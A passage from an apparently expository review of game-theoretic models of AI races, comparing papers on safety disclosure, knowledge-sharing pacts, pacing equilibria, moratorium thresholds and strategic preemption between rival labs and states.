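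The article uses the atomic bomb as evidence on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work much better, and spending rose sharply. This shows that governments invest more once they expect a project to succeed, but not that a small lead had become more valuable, which is what m measures. None of these cases includes a measure of how much safety the states gave up, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

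### Capabilities, budgets and secrets that change

The model treats each state's capability as fixed and independent of its rival's. But a laggard can gain from the leader's work, as the Soviet Union did when spying probably brought its bomb forward by a year or two. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) reports that Chinese AI developers do so today, and lists smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) among the American sources of Chinese capability. The gap would then depend partly on how fast the leader moves and how well it guards its models.

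The model also fixes budgets because, the article says, such races are usually too short for states to increase military spending greatly. But a state can quickly move money to one project. The article's examples include the Manhattan Project, which reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944, and NASA, which received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966.

Finally, nobody in the model chooses what to reveal, but *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) makes disclosure a decision. A laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI model is dangerous can warn the public so that others can prepare. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. The rival then decides whether to speed up.

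Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this, and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if every laboratory had to report. Over a wide range of conditions, the rival speeds up after only some warnings. Within that range, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the rival, so the rival speeds up in response four times as often.

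Warnings can still be worthwhile. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm it, it warns only when that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival, so voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk. A subsidy removes this guarantee because a laboratory may then publish for the money. Ding also finds that adding a confidential reporting channel can make each public warning much less likely to provoke the rival.

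### Disclosing AI capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend public knowledge of capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and more secrecy near the end. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI and cited experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away. AI has advanced much faster than those experts expected. By April 2026, as Ding recounts, Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote that timelines might be shorter than previously thought.

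If AI is now in a late and decisive stage, the article's advice favours secrecy about capabilities. Otherwise, the case for openness is still weaker than the article suggests, because under the corrected calculation private information is also safer in the main example at moderate decisiveness. Neither conclusion applies to safety findings, which everyone in the model already has.

In the model, the leader's choice of safety level also depends on how its lead compares with the delay that full precautions would cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Suppose there is no luck, both sides know the gap and e is 0.9. If full precautions caused a six-month delay, a seven-month lead would be enough for complete safety. If they caused a two-year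 delay, the leader would choose a safety level of only about 0.3.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of that delay, and public comparisons can miss a developer's strongest models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that rivals see each other's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. Even a government that follows every public benchmark may therefore be closer to the private case than to the public one.

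## When self-interest leads rivals to slow down

A common argument for pessimism is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. *Against racing to AGI* describes and disputes this view. Rivals can escape the dilemma without an outside enforcer in two ways. If they meet repeatedly, each can hold back on the condition that the other does too, and a bad enough shared disaster can change the payoffs so that racing is no longer the better choice.

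### A pact that enforces itself

Stafford and Trager take the first route in *The IAEA Solution*. Two states accumulate knowledge of AI, and one starts ahead by at least one discovery. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery could be the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Earlier discoveries also bring a benefit, which a state gets in full if it alone has the discovery and splits with its rival if both have it.

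Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the terms, the pact ends for good and the race resumes. The leader loses half the benefit of everything it shares, but it is certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning and receives a growing stock of knowledge without doing the work. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader does research.

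In the paper's main numerical example, the pact works only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching no matter how far behind it fell. If discoveries are worth less, a distant laggard accepts a pact or drops out without one. If they are worth too much, no pact works at any gap.

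Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept the pact however large the gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer it.

Sharing discoveries with the laggard can keep it out of the race in cases where paying it would fail. Under a cash deal, the gap grows with each discovery until the laggard can no longer compete and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move won't start paying. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. There are also cases where only cash works.

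The pact can also survive poor monitoring. In one variant, the laggard can do research in secret, but a failure would expose the research. The laggard may still comply if the breakthrough is far off, or if failures are likely or costly. In another variant, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement always has some chance of collapsing, because an unlucky leader can run out of discoveries to share.

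The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the paper's real-world case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final text of 1968 promised them civilian nuclear technology. The results are harder to judge, because some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The model can hardly capture this problem, because the leader always stays the same distance ahead. Failures in the model also cause recurring losses but never end the race, and neither state chooses how careful to be.

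### Keeping pace with safety

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh recount these calls in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

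In one model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. After that, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at a rate λ, called the hazard. The hazard can grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety, but in the simplest case it is constant.

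At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with safety. If they both pace, they advance at speed g, and their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger. Racing gives the full growth rate, but the hazard reduces expected profits at a rate λ. Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

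λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and joint growth is 0.02 a year, the hazard must be at least 0.01, or about 1 per cent a year.

Above this level, pacing is an equilibrium, because a firm that surged ahead would start a race that leaves it worse off. But racing can be an equilibrium too. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that never does, gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. This becomes worthwhile only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.03, there are three ranges:

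- Below a hazard of 0.01, the firms race and pacing can't last.
- Between 0.01 and 0.025, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 0.025, pacing is still an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Pausing is also less attractive if safety starts far behind, because existing systems remain dangerous during the pause. With a hazard of 0.02 and a discount rate of 0.05 a year, tied firms would pause if safety could catch up within about nine years. If it needed longer, they would race, even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

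Safety research can help or hurt in this model. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard needed for pacing from 0.01 to 0.004. But if g stays at 0.5 and a discovery reduces the hazard itself from 0.012 to 0.008, pacing collapses because the hazard is now below the 0.01 needed. The second case is risk compensation, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race.

Fudenberg and Koh model the players as firms that care only about profits. They don't model states, but they suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. They note that pacing would be easier if firms took society's losses into account.

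### Secret progress

A firm can respond to a rival's acceleration only after seeing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay of L between building a system and deploying it lets a cheating firm gain a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices, where g is the slower pace as a fraction of full speed. If g is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed progress, and the rival can never close it if the cheating firm keeps racing.

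In the example above, at a hazard of exactly 0.01, any delay makes pacing impossible. At 0.012, pacing remains possible with a delay of up to about three and a half years. If the growth, hazard and discount rates were all ten times higher, the limit would be about four months. Above 0.025, pacing is possible with any delay, but joint racing is now an equilibrium at every hazard. The calculation assumes that a system earns nothing and poses no danger before deployment, so it leaves out accidents during internal use.

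Openness helps in this model because it lets rivals respond to cheating. They can't do that in the Armstrong model, where each rival chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

Agreements to pause also lose value over time, according to Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, because computing power keeps growing and a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In an illustrative example, a follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

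### A single choice between racing and pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues look for payoffs that would make two states accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A logistic contest like the one in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model decides the winner partly by luck, and racing adds 0.15 to a state's score. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C.

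In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little luck (m = 10), two equally capable states each win half the time if both pause. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, so it gains by racing unless C is at least 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses wins only 18 per cent of the time, so pausing makes sense only if C is at least 8.9. Between those thresholds, both states might pause or both might race, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Halving m to 5 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

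Unequal states can make different choices. If one leads by 0.2 and m is 10, the leader will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause lets the laggard win 38 per cent of the time.

Costs of 1.6 and 8.9 both fit within Armstrong and colleagues' enmity scale, although Roussel and colleagues present costs above 1 as a departure from the Armstrong model. Only the relative distances between payoffs matter, so W and the cost, C, can be converted into an enmity, e, of W/(1 + C). A cost of 1.6 is equivalent to an e of 0.39, and a cost of 8.9 to an e of 0.10.

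The restriction to two choices matters more. If equal rivals could reduce their safety by any amount, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, they would choose a safety level of about 0.5 at an e of 0.39. Full caution would be stable only if e fell to 0.2, which requires a C of 4 instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues defend this restriction as closer to how governments decide, but a moratorium that let each side cheat a little would be harder to sustain than their thresholds imply.

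A mutual pause in this model still ends with one state winning, so it resembles fully careful development more than a lasting ban. The paper argues that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. That evidence shows growing concern, but not how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

### Why a larger disaster might not deter anyone

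David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and gives the first player to deploy it a prize of V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, then deploying first is worth

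πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out, and a player prefers to go first whenever πV exceeds I.

Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. If D is 10,000, the figures become −1,930 and −2,000. Going first is better by 70 in both cases, although both players would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry when D is large. If D is 1,000 and the player puts the probability that the rival's system is safe at only 0.7, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170.

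The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by modelling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if the player waits, and that the outcome is worth 0 if neither deploys. With D at 1,000, waiting is worth −200q, so going first is better only if q is above 0.65. With D at 10,000, q must be above 0.965. The size of the disaster therefore matters if there is a real chance that the rival will also hold back.

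The models' other assumptions about winning, learning and harm differ as well.

| Model | Winning | Learning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The IAEA Solution* | The first state to reach an unknown threshold wins | Research brings discoveries, and the laggard can safely use those the leader has tested | Failures impose repeated costs on both states |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Nobody wins outright; profits depend on relative capability | Safety advances at a fixed speed, even during a pause | A disaster ends both firms' profits |
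| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Ability, speed and luck decide a single contest | None; a pause is safe by assumption | A catastrophe costs both states C |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The first player to deploy takes nearly everything | Safety improves with time, but the choice to deploy ignores the value of waiting longer together | A catastrophe costs both players D |

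In the first three models, one side's restraint can lead to an outcome where both hold back. In Tan's model, waiting only changes who deploys. The models therefore differ on whether a limited AI disaster would slow the race by convincing everyone of the danger. A higher hazard or a higher C favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Roussel and colleagues'. Tan expects such a warning to achieve little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize, since an equal split would remove the reason to go first.

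### How much of the racing comes from the prize?

Companies that shared the prize would still have a reason to race, because they ignore the losses that their speed imposes on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates this cause from competition for the prize in an illustrative calibration with three companies, which is not an estimate for real companies or states. The calibration assumes a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lower the risk to 6 per cent.

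When racing carries a 75 per cent risk, the contest for the prize explains an average of 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, and the ignored losses explain the rest. When the risk is 25 per cent, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. These are averages because the two causes reinforce each other, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still present. In the 75 per cent case, ending the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap if that happens first, but only the remaining 39 per cent if the companies already take full account of the danger that their own research creates.
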